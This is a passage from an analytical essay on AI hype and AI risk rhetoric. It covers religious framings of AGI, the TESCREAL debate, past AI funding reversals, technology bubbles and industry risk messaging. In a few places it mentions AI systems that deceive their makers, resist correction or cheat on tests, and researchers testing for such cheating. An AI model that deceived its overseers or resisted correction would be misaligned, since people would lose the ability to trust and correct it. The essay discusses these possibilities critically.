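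Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a journalist's history of OpenAI, describes the best-known rituals. Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy at a retreat. The effigy represented an AI that had seemed to share human aims but turned out to be deceitful, and Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI's duty would be to destroy it. He also led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI". On another occasion he spoke of building a bunker before releasing AGI, and a researcher told Hao that Sutskever was among those who expected AGI to bring about a rapture.

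These scenes show that some people at the top of OpenAI didn't treat AGI merely as a slogan for investors. They are weaker evidence that the beliefs were irrational, because the word "rapture" was a colleague's and a cautious engineer could also endorse destroying a system that has deceived its makers.

Other evidence of ritual is either more literal or much weaker. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future with the American tax authorities for the worship of a godhead based on AI. It is certainly a religion, but a very small one. He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and announced a revival in 2023, when he said it had a couple of thousand followers.

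In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport retells a story from the philosopher Meghan Sullivan about a technology leader who attended an optional Mass during a meeting at the Vatican. The man, who wasn't Catholic, told her he was building something that would change life and wanted to keep in touch with what humans had always cared about. Newport found this chilling and says AI companies act as both "priest and prophet". But the man could equally have been admitting that his industry doesn't know what people should value and that an older institution might.

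Andreessen's 2023 manifesto presents a moral code, repeating "we believe" like a creed. Belsunces Gonçalves connects its line about murder to the deaths that Andreessen thinks AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, feels an opposing duty. He told AP that he felt "somewhat responsible" for the technology and was trying to wake people up. Neither man needs a religion to reach his conclusion. A doctor who thinks a vaccine will save lives also thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths, and whether she is right depends on the vaccine's effects.

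### Prophets who deny being prophets

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, who work on media, the Hebrew Bible and philosophy respectively, argue that company heads, scientists and popular writers act as intermediaries between AI and the public, and that they unknowingly re-enact the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. These prophets appeared when empires were unstable, explained what was happening and told people how to survive. The three scholars call the shared template "prophetic memory". It survives in the wider culture, so people in Silicon Valley can follow it without having read Jeremiah.

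Lagerkvist and colleagues' most persuasive example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that AI could extinguish consciousness and turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness", much as Jeremiah saw heavens that had no light. Both treat the catastrophe as avoidable. In the Bible, a prophet's presence was a reason for hope because it meant that people might still change course. Lagerkvist and colleagues therefore think that AI prophecy reassures as well as frightens. It makes a confusing technology seem like something a few gifted people can understand and explain.

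Other examples are much weaker. The authors connect Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" with the Hebrew words for a seer, but the passage they quote is his prediction that language models will challenge Google's search engine. They admit that the phrase sounds commonplace but reply that what matters is who says it. Their treatment of denials has a similar problem. When Harari says he is no prophet, they point out that Amos said the same. As with Barkett's self-exemption move, the theory is confirmed whether a speaker accepts the role or rejects it.

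The authors also chose their material by searching for articles that combined AI with apocalypse, doomsday and end times, and then following leads from those articles. They say they weren't trying to be comprehensive. Such a sample can show how apocalyptic talk about AI works, but not how much of the talk about AI is apocalyptic.

Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge that biblical prophets claimed to speak for a god, while AI prophets speak from technical knowledge gained through study and practice. They treat this knowledge as a kind of external source, comparable to the deity. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to listen, because other specialists can inspect and dispute technical knowledge, and nobody could do that with a vision.

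Secular warnings can take the same form. In 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto against nuclear war, signed by Albert Einstein and others. The signatories wrote that the way to "a new Paradise" lay open if readers could remember their humanity, and that otherwise they faced the risk of "universal death". The manifesto has a turning point, salvation, doom, and a small group of learned men telling everyone else what to do. But the danger from nuclear weapons was real, so apocalyptic form alone is not a reason to dismiss a warning.

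Tegmark uses the religion comparison as part of a safety argument. He calls building AGI a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God" and says that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for an afterlife. He also helped to organise the letter asking laboratories to pause, which gathered more than 33,000 signatures. He sees the companies' faith as one of the things that make them dangerous. The comparison can also be part of a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was promoting his own company's AI when he said on a podcast that people who talk of building one true AI sound "almost as if they think they're creating God or something".

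Lagerkvist and colleagues end by recalling that the Hebrew Bible distinguishes true prophets from false ones partly by whether their predictions come true. They apply this test to AI and conclude that we will have to wait. That is a fair statement of what biblical exegesis can settle, but it may be too pessimistic, because the outcomes of some predictions about AI are already known.

### Believers as dupes

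Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, criticises how other critics use the comparison. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, she discusses the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls belief in AI's coming age a secular religion to expose believers as people who claim to follow science but have really found a substitute for church. Van Geuns replies that scholars of religion soon learn that trying to correct or rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals". She considers the term "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", meaning that it should prompt researchers to find out why the promise appeals to people.

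Van Geuns's own answer is that the promise depends on a handover from one age to the next. Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress. She notices that this turns everything people have written into raw material, which companies train their models on and then rent back by subscription. This is a good argument about ownership, and it holds whether or not the models ever become superintelligent. Her claim that the promoters of the new age are sure people have nothing to lose is less fair, since Altman has signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

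Interpretation and ethnography are well suited to the work Van Geuns is asking for. An interpreter can show which older stories a text draws on. An ethnographer, who spends months or years inside a community, can find out how newcomers learn its beliefs, whom they listen to and what happens to people who doubt. These findings could change how much weight outsiders give to agreement within a laboratory. If staff who expect slow progress lose status or leave, agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. But neither method can show whether AGI is near or whether it would be dangerous, because answering those questions requires studying the systems themselves.

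### TESCREAL and the line from eugenics

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Torres and Timnit Gebru argue that much of the drive to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, a movement that sought to improve the human population by influencing who had children. They call the ideas that connect the two TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies.

| Ideology | Main idea | A person or body associated with it |
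|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from around 1990 | Max More's Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | A self-improving AI will leave human intelligence far behind | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | People or their successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
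| Rationalism | People can train themselves to think more accurately | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Nick Bostrom |

Torres explained in a 2023 discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the acronym began as a way to save space, because listing the beliefs and affiliations of every person in the paper became unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with Goertzel and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

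Torres then describes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists wanted to change a population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. The second came with genetic engineering in the 1970s, which offered a way to modify individuals directly. Torres argues that transhumanism connects the two because first-wave eugenicists developed it. They asked why anyone should stop at perfecting humanity when it might be possible to surpass it. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a president of the British Eugenics Society.

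The main link to AI is Goertzel. Gebru says she found it when she read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, and then his writings on Cosmism. She concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond humanity. She and Torres also cite attitudes within the movement. For example, they say that leading longtermists approvingly quote the work of Charles Murray, an American writer on intelligence whom Torres calls a noted racist. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that such attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalised groups, and that the builders use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

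The early part of this history is well supported. Huxley held both positions, and many philosophers describe transhumanism as a liberal form of eugenics. The later part has to explain much more with much less evidence. For instance, the history of eugenics is not needed to explain why Hinton, a neural-network researcher, said in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his view of how soon machines would outthink people.

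The *First Monday* paper that presents the genealogy also makes a separate argument that deserves more attention. According to its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI. Whether this is true doesn't depend on what Huxley believed. The argument also supports the case for AI safety, since safety advocates fear powerful systems that nobody can test.

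### Objections to the thesis

The most thorough published reply is *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan. Brennan grants that the concept helps outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer a shared creed from shared premises. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

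Defenders could answer that the thesis never required a single creed. In a summary for general readers, the organisation Globaia notes that people associated with one ideology may not hold all the views in the bundle, and that many who work on AI don't know how close they are to the bundle. This caveat protects the thesis from Brennan's objection but makes it less informative about any particular person who warns about AI.

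Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years. Longtermism could support either priority. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, which for a longtermist is enough to justify drastic measures. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) similarly finds that longtermism can inspire warnings about AGI or make building it seem necessary.

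A person who counts trillions of future lives will act on a much smaller probability of catastrophe than someone who counts only people now living, so Brennan goes too far in saying that the philosophy isn't really relevant. Gebru recalls an acquaintance telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence made AI the most important cause. Brennan replies that hardly anyone reasons like this now, because people who worry about AI generally think superintelligence is coming soon. If so, critics have to challenge that forecast, because the case for worrying depends on it.

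Some replies attack the method behind the thesis. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) lists an article against it by James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, with "conspiracy theories" in the title. The accusation of conspiracy theorizing is unfair, since Bostrom's memberships were public. *Against TESCREALISM* makes the better objection that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with some bad ones, as people do when they attack moderate Muslims by talking about extremists. The TESCREAL group is less arbitrary than that, because its members shared offices and ideas, but the objection still applies.

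Arguments from genealogy can also be used against the people who make them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* claims, and may be right, that Torres and Gebru's own language about millenarianism echoes twentieth-century theological disputes over determinism and Christian hopes for a perfected world. Van Geuns adds that eugenics was ordinary science in its day and that statistics developed alongside it. If that kind of ancestry discredited a field, it would also discredit the statistics that researchers use to measure bias in algorithms.

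These objections matter because some AI ethics researchers, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), use the thesis to argue that the ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A movement's attitudes and funders are relevant evidence about its moral legitimacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, draws on Gebru and Torres to ask whether the humanity that safety advocates want to save includes Black people. It also argues that fear of apocalypse has spurred members of the movement to try to build AGI first. A safety advocate should take both charges seriously, but could accept them and still believe that AGI would be dangerous.

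Torres, one of the best-known critics of AI prophecy, shares a good deal of the prophets' alarm. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the present rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of "when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

### Enchanted determinism

Religious language can also affect who gets blamed when an AI system does harm. Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford make this argument in *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), a paper about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern science had disenchanted the world by making everything seem calculable in principle. Deep learning works by calculation, but its makers often can't explain how it reaches a result, and they describe it in the language of magic.

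Enchanted determinism is the claim that a system is both mysterious and extremely accurate. The claim of accuracy persuades people to use the system on job applicants or criminal suspects, and the mystery then makes it hard to ask anyone why it reached a particular decision. Campolo and Crawford argue that this shields the system's creators from accountability while it goes on classifying people. One of their cases is research that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, which Sharma also gives as an example of impossible AI.

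A more recent example is Altman calling his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". Scott and Klassen see the same pattern across the industry. They call technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path and society has to follow, a "marketing tool of enchantment". People who believe a technology was inevitable are less likely to ask who designed it or whether they could have had a different one.

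The mystery is partly real, however, because researchers have only a limited understanding of how large models work. Safety advocates cite this fact in support of the goals step and as a reason for restraint. Campolo and Crawford's criticism applies most strongly to a company that admits it can't explain its system and then sells it for decisions about people's lives.

This criticism can also apply to safety advocates. When they describe a disaster entirely in terms of what a superintelligence would want and do, they leave out the executives who trained it, connected it to the internet and ignored the test results. Nothing in the four steps requires this omission. An advocate can say that a system might resist correction and also name the people who would be responsible for building it.

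## Historical comparison: earlier technology booms and industries that faced questions of danger

Historians and economists can compare AI with earlier technologies by examining what became of similar promises and how other industries spoke about the harm their products might do. They can do this without deciding whether AI's leaders believe their own claims. Critics of AI hype often infer that the present boom will end in a crash, and some that the dangers will disappear with the investment. History gives real support to the idea of a crash, but hardly any to the idea that a crash would settle how dangerous AI is.

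### The hype cycle and its critics

The hype cycle is the best-known account of how technology booms unfold. According to Word Spy's *hype cycle*, Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, popularised the term in a January 1995 report, building on Howard Fosdick's earlier "hype curve". Gartner now publishes yearly charts that place technologies along the curve.

The curve has five phases. A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product, according to Gartner's own description, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *Hype Cycles 2013*. A few success stories then carry the technology to a "peak of inflated expectations". When products fail to deliver, interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". The companies that survive improve their products on a "slope of enlightenment", and the technology then reaches a "plateau of productivity", where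 people use it routinely.

There is only poor evidence that the cycle is "inevitable", as Fenn called it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the pattern and found that the reports didn't fit together as the model requires. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They found that the shape of the hype varied a lot, and that some fields coped with disappointment better than others. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, Icon Ventures concludes that the charts' predictions held up "not that well".

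Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes a review of every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, which concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle. The reviewer thinks the cycle seems true because people remember that many technologies they use today were overhyped at first, and forget the ones that never recovered. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that other scholars have called the hype cycle a folk theory.

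A critic who says that AI is "at the peak" is therefore relying on a pattern that most technologies don't follow. The curve also ends with a technology that works, which the critic may not want to concede. And because the curve tracks expectations, even an accurate position on it wouldn't show what an AI system can do.

### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations studies the same booms more carefully. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking at the future instead of into it, by studying how people use predictions to raise resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. The field's founding claim, quoted in Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017), is that expectations are "performative". A prediction attracts allies, whose money and work can help make it true.

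Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle of promises and requirements. Someone makes a vague promise about a possible world. Funders and engineers turn it into specific functions that the technology must perform. These requirements justify a grant or project, which lets researchers work for a time without having to sell anything. Their results support a new and usually more precise promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between the promise and the technology may shrink with each round, although Borup and Konrad stress that it doesn't always.

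Moore's law is a familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers came to use the prediction as a timetable because each expected its rivals to meet it, and they roughly kept to it for decades.

If inflated promises attract hundreds of billions of dollars and a large share of the world's best engineers, they make very capable AI more likely. This complicates any attempt to weaken the capability step of the safety argument by pointing to hype.

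Money can't overcome every obstacle, however. Brown and Michael write that "the past is littered with failed futures", and their example is xenotransplantation, transplanting animal organs into people. Enthusiasts had expected a convenient supply of organs, but human bodies reject animal tissue, and animal diseases might pass to patients. The field seemed a good example of disappointment when Brown and Michael published, but such judgments sometimes need revising. In 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into a man, who lived for two months.

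Sramek and Yatani (2025) argue in *Research as Resistance* that academics also contribute to the AI boom. They complain that the 2024 CHI conference, a leading venue for research on how people use computers, included hundreds of papers on new uses of generative AI. They argue that publications are a kind of capital that academics exchange for grants and jobs, and that the many uncritical papers lend respectability to the boom. They add that talk of the dangers of superintelligence can attract further attention and investment. Their evidence linking research to the boom is mostly that publications and company valuations rose together, which would also happen if researchers were studying a technology that had started to work.

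### Three reversals in AI research

Sramek and Yatani quote the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who in 2018 called AI "a story we computer scientists made up to help us get funding". Computer scientists had won funding with that story several times before, and each time the funders eventually lost patience.

In July 1958 the United States Navy presented the perceptron, a learning system by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about fifty attempts, a simulation on an IBM computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy planned to spend about $100,000 building the first one.

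A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It adjusts the weights after a mistake. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what such machines could not do. The simplest task they can't do is to output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so *t* can't be below 0. Each input must produce a "yes" on its own, so *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, so any weights that get the other cases right also produce a wrong "yes" when both inputs are on.

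Interest in neural networks, already fading, fell further. Researchers knew that extra layers of artificial neurons would remove the limit, but they had no widely accepted way to train them until the 1980s. The Navy's prediction was far too early, but it was at least partly right about the method. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers that write and hold conversations, and related systems interpret images.

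The second reversal happened in Britain, where researchers at Edinburgh hoped to build general-purpose intelligent robots. Their robot Freddy could eventually assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report he wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, it has a hundred possible sequences to search after two steps and a million after six, so methods that work on toy problems fail in the real world. The council cut its support, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities.

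Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed, and by one estimate it saved the company $40 million a year. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan costing about $400 million to build computers that would reason logically and converse in ordinary language. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might take the lead. The United States started its own programme, worth about $1 billion, and Britain went back to funding AI.

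Expert systems were expensive to maintain, because every change in the business required new rules, and they failed abruptly on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became cheaper and faster. Japan's Fifth Generation project built working parallel computers but not the conversational machines it had aimed for, and few companies wanted what it produced.

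These episodes are good evidence that AI researchers and their funders set dates too early. They are weaker evidence about today's systems, because a different technical obstacle stopped each one: single-layer neural networks could not represent some simple patterns, the number of possibilities to search grew too fast, and people could not write enough rules by hand. A sceptic who appeals to the AI winters needs to name the obstacle that will stop present methods. There may well be one, but the earlier winters don't show what it is.

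The three programmes raised money with promises, sometimes helped by competition with a foreign rival, and none relied on warnings of extinction. If AI companies now use catastrophe as advertising, they are using a tactic that the field did not need in its earlier booms.

### Railways, radio and online toys

Critics who predict a financial crash have a firmer basis for comparison, because economists have studied bubbles systematically. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch try to avoid looking only at famous disasters by listing fifty-eight major technologies (the publisher's description says eighty-eight), including some that didn't lead to a bubble. According to Merchant's summary of the results, quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio produced bubbles, while lasers, freon and FM radio became large businesses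 without one.

Goldfarb and Kirsch find that a bubble is more likely when people are very uncertain about how a technology will make money, when investors can buy "pure plays" (companies that do little else and so rise or fall with the technology), when novices are investing, and when there is a good story about the technology's commercial future. The British railway boom of the 1840s, the dot-com years and AI all closely match these four conditions, although the entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

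| Condition | British railways, 1840s | Dot-com companies, late 1990s | AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody knew how much traffic a new line would carry | Nobody knew which online businesses would turn a profit | Nobody knows how much customers will pay once competition sets in |
| Pure plays | Each line had its own company and shares | Young internet companies sold shares to the public | The chip maker Nvidia is close to one, and Anthropic is preparing a share offering |
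| Novice investors | People of modest means could buy shares for a small deposit | Many people began trading shares online | Savers own AI companies through retirement funds, often without choosing them |
| Story | Railways will remake trade and travel | "Get big fast" | AGI will do most of the work that people do |

British railway shares roughly doubled in value in the two and a half years to the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Over the same period the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000. Many shareholders lost their savings, but the railways remained after the crash.

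Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* recalls the dot-com story that an online shop should "get big fast". Goldfarb and Kirsch begin with Toby Lenk, head of the online toyshop eToys, who boasted that it was losing money "on purpose" to build its brand. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. eToys filed for bankruptcy in March 2001. Lenk had also believed that traditional shops were finished. Toys "R" Us did close its American shops in 2018, because of heavy debt and competition that included online retailers, but Lenk's being right about shopping didn't help people who had bought eToys shares.

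Radio is an even clearer case because the technology worked throughout the boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. The share did not regain its 1929 price until the 1960s, when the company was making most of its money from television.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, offers an explanation of technology bubbles that doesn't require investors to be foolish. When a technology is new, nobody knows how productive it is, but only a small part of the economy depends on it. Investors can diversify, so the risk hardly lowers what they will pay for shares, and good news pushes prices up. As adoption spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, and diversifying no longer protects investors from the risk. They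 demand a higher return for bearing it, so share prices fall even though the technology is succeeding. American data on railways from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005 support the model's predictions. In the model, bubbles can be recognised only in hindsight, and they are largest when a technology's productivity is uncertain and it spreads fast.

### How AI finances look in late 2026

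AI is both uncertain and spreading fast, and the sums are enormous. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI's CFO had put the figure for 2025 at over $20 billion (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). A single source told Reuters that the annual revenue run rate of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had passed $65 billion (August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). All these figures are unaudited and annualised, meaning that they scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months.

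The valuations are even less solid. According to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation about two-thirds higher than in March and some twenty times its reported annual revenue. That valuation was OpenAI's target, which auditors do not check.

Capital spending is easier to verify because the largest spenders are listed companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the four companies' planned spending for the year 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from audited annual accounts, while the 2026 figure is a plan. Both include some spending unrelated to AI. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled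 its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (August 2026). Quarterly results get a lighter review than a full audit. Much of Nvidia's revenue also comes from the four companies' capital spending, so the two should not be counted as separate signs of demand.

It is unclear whether users will eventually pay for all this. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble* suggests watching how quickly firms adopt AI and how high its prices stay, since slow adoption would make the investments look too optimistic. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of firms reported any effect on their operating profits, no more than before. OpenAI and Anthropic already have very large revenues, unlike companies such as eToys. Lenk claimed that eToys' revenue was rising by 40% a month, but its sales never came close to theirs.

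Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* makes the strongest case for financial alarm. Eight technology companies account for nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so ordinary savers would lose money in a crash. Companies are building data centres with borrowed money, much of it from lightly regulated private lenders, and many of the loans fall due within a few years. AI could therefore transform the economy and there could still be a crash, if the change came more slowly than lenders expect. A crash might also leave less behind than the railway companies did, because their track lasted for decades and AI chips become outdated in a few years.

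Scherer thinks critics of the industry help inflate the bubble. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs, a number that came from asking ChatGPT. Sanders's warning is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense unless the number turns out to be right.

But the two threats contrasted in Scherer's title aren't mutually exclusive. As he says, his financial argument holds even if AI proves transformative, so it can't show that AI won't be. To dismiss the apocalypse, he needs his separate argument that language models predict plausible text without understanding anything and will always make errors. That would count against the capability step if it made the models useless for serious work. He cites a 2025 study in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but it tested tools from early that year. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does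 that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes later research that found up to 180% more coding activity, though only 30% more software releases. The increase in releases is disappointing given how much more code was written, but a tool that couldn't do serious work would be unlikely to produce it.

A crash would still affect AI safety. Companies with less money would train fewer large models, which might give researchers and governments more time. Those companies might also lay off safety staff before engineers. Neither effect would change whether a sufficiently capable system would resist correction.

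### Tobacco and nuclear power

Most industries with a dangerous product have told the public that it is safe. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, begins in December 1953, when the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had linked smoking to disease, and the government might act. The executives decided to keep asking for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their slogan. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril says the nuclear industry, which faced a real risk of catastrophe, always played down the likelihood or size of an accident.

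AI companies do the opposite when they warn that their future products might end civilisation. Kayser-Bril thinks these warnings divert politicians from documented harms and make the companies look like the only ones able to control their products. He also links the warnings to the later weakening of the European Union's AI Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

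The contrast is real, but it has more than one possible explanation. Tobacco companies denied the danger because admitting it would have driven away customers and invited lawsuits. If danger normally hurts sales, a company that volunteers a warning may be sincere, or may have found an unusual market in which danger helps. The tobacco comparison can't settle which, but it does suggest that the timing of the harm matters. Cigarette makers faced claims from people who were already ill, while nobody can yet sue over harm from a future system. Kayser-Bril says that experts for Meta and YouTube, which were accused in court of designing addictive products, argued that the evidence was too weak. So technology companies can respond to claims of present harm as tobacco companies did, and still speak quite differently about future harm.

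His other precedent is less convincing. He says that in 2013 Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules, to block a planned high-speed railway in California. Even if that was Musk's motive, the hyperloop was an attractive product that didn't exist, so the example shows how a promise can divert attention but is weak evidence about warnings.

The nuclear record is also more mixed than Kayser-Bril allows. In the 1950s, American companies told Congress that they would not build reactors unless the law limited their liability for accidents. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year, Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. The companies reassured the public about catastrophe but treated it as a serious risk before Congress, when their own money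 was at stake. An industry can therefore profit from admitting a danger that is real.

### Nanotechnology and grey goo

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, is the closest parallel to AI, because the same people argued that it could bring enormous benefits and that it could cause a catastrophe. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They could repair diseased cells and make goods very cheaply. But if replicating machines escaped and could use ordinary matter as raw material, they might turn the living world into more copies of themselves, an outcome known as grey goo.

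The promised benefits and the feared catastrophe both depended on machines that could copy themselves. Such a machine can produce vast quantities of goods, and for the same reason it can get out of control. AI safety arguments have a similar structure, since a system that can out-think every scientist could cure diseases, but people might be unable to correct it.

Large-scale government funding for nanotechnology began in January 2000, when President Bill Clinton announced a national initiative and asked for nearly $500 million for its first year. He spoke of stronger materials and of finding tumours when they were only a few cells in size, not of assemblers. Three months later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that gave grey goo as one reason to abandon some kinds of research. In Britain, Prince Charles raised concerns about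 nanotechnology in 2003.

The leaders of the funded field treated the warnings as a threat. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a prominent supporter of the initiative, argued that assemblers were impossible because the "fingers" a machine needed to handle atoms would be too fat to fit in the available space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley was attacking, and that enzymes already assemble molecules in every living cell. At the end of their published exchange in 2003, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

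In 2004, Borup and Konrad described "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term that gathered existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry under a "golden" promise. They noted that risks had played only a minor part until then but were becoming more important. That same year, Drexler and a co-author argued that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need free-living replicators, and Drexler said he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo". Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed grey goo as a concern for the foreseeable future and recommended closer attention to whether loose nanoparticles might be toxic.

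The great promise of nanotechnology has not been fulfilled, and the catastrophe has not happened. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Nanotechnology has produced better coatings, sunscreens and medicines, and the fatty nanoparticles that carry some Covid-19 vaccines.

This case gives critics of AI hype some support. A community of intelligent people spent years on a catastrophe that depended on a machine nobody knew how to build, while the toxicity of real particles needed attention. But the case counts against the claim that warnings of danger serve as advertising. Once substantial funding was available, its recipients stopped talking about the catastrophe and the radical promise because they thought fear would hurt their funding, whereas the leading AI companies still talk about both.

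AI also differs from nanotechnology in the evidence available. Smalley and Drexler were arguing about a machine that existed only on paper, and no experiment could show how a partly working assembler behaved. Researchers can give an AI system a task, see whether it cheats or resists instructions, and repeat the test on its successor. They still can't test the superintelligence that people fear most, so part of the argument about AI remains as theoretical as the argument about assemblers.

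### How much weight the comparisons can bear

Anyone can reach a preferred conclusion by choosing the right precedent. A sceptic can cite the perceptron and grey goo, while someone who is worried can cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. The best protection against this selective use of history is Goldfarb and Kirsch's approach, which includes technologies that had no bubble, but nobody has assembled a comparable list of predicted technological catastrophes. Such a list would need to include the warnings that people heeded, which are hard to classify because, when precautions were taken and no disaster followed, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked.

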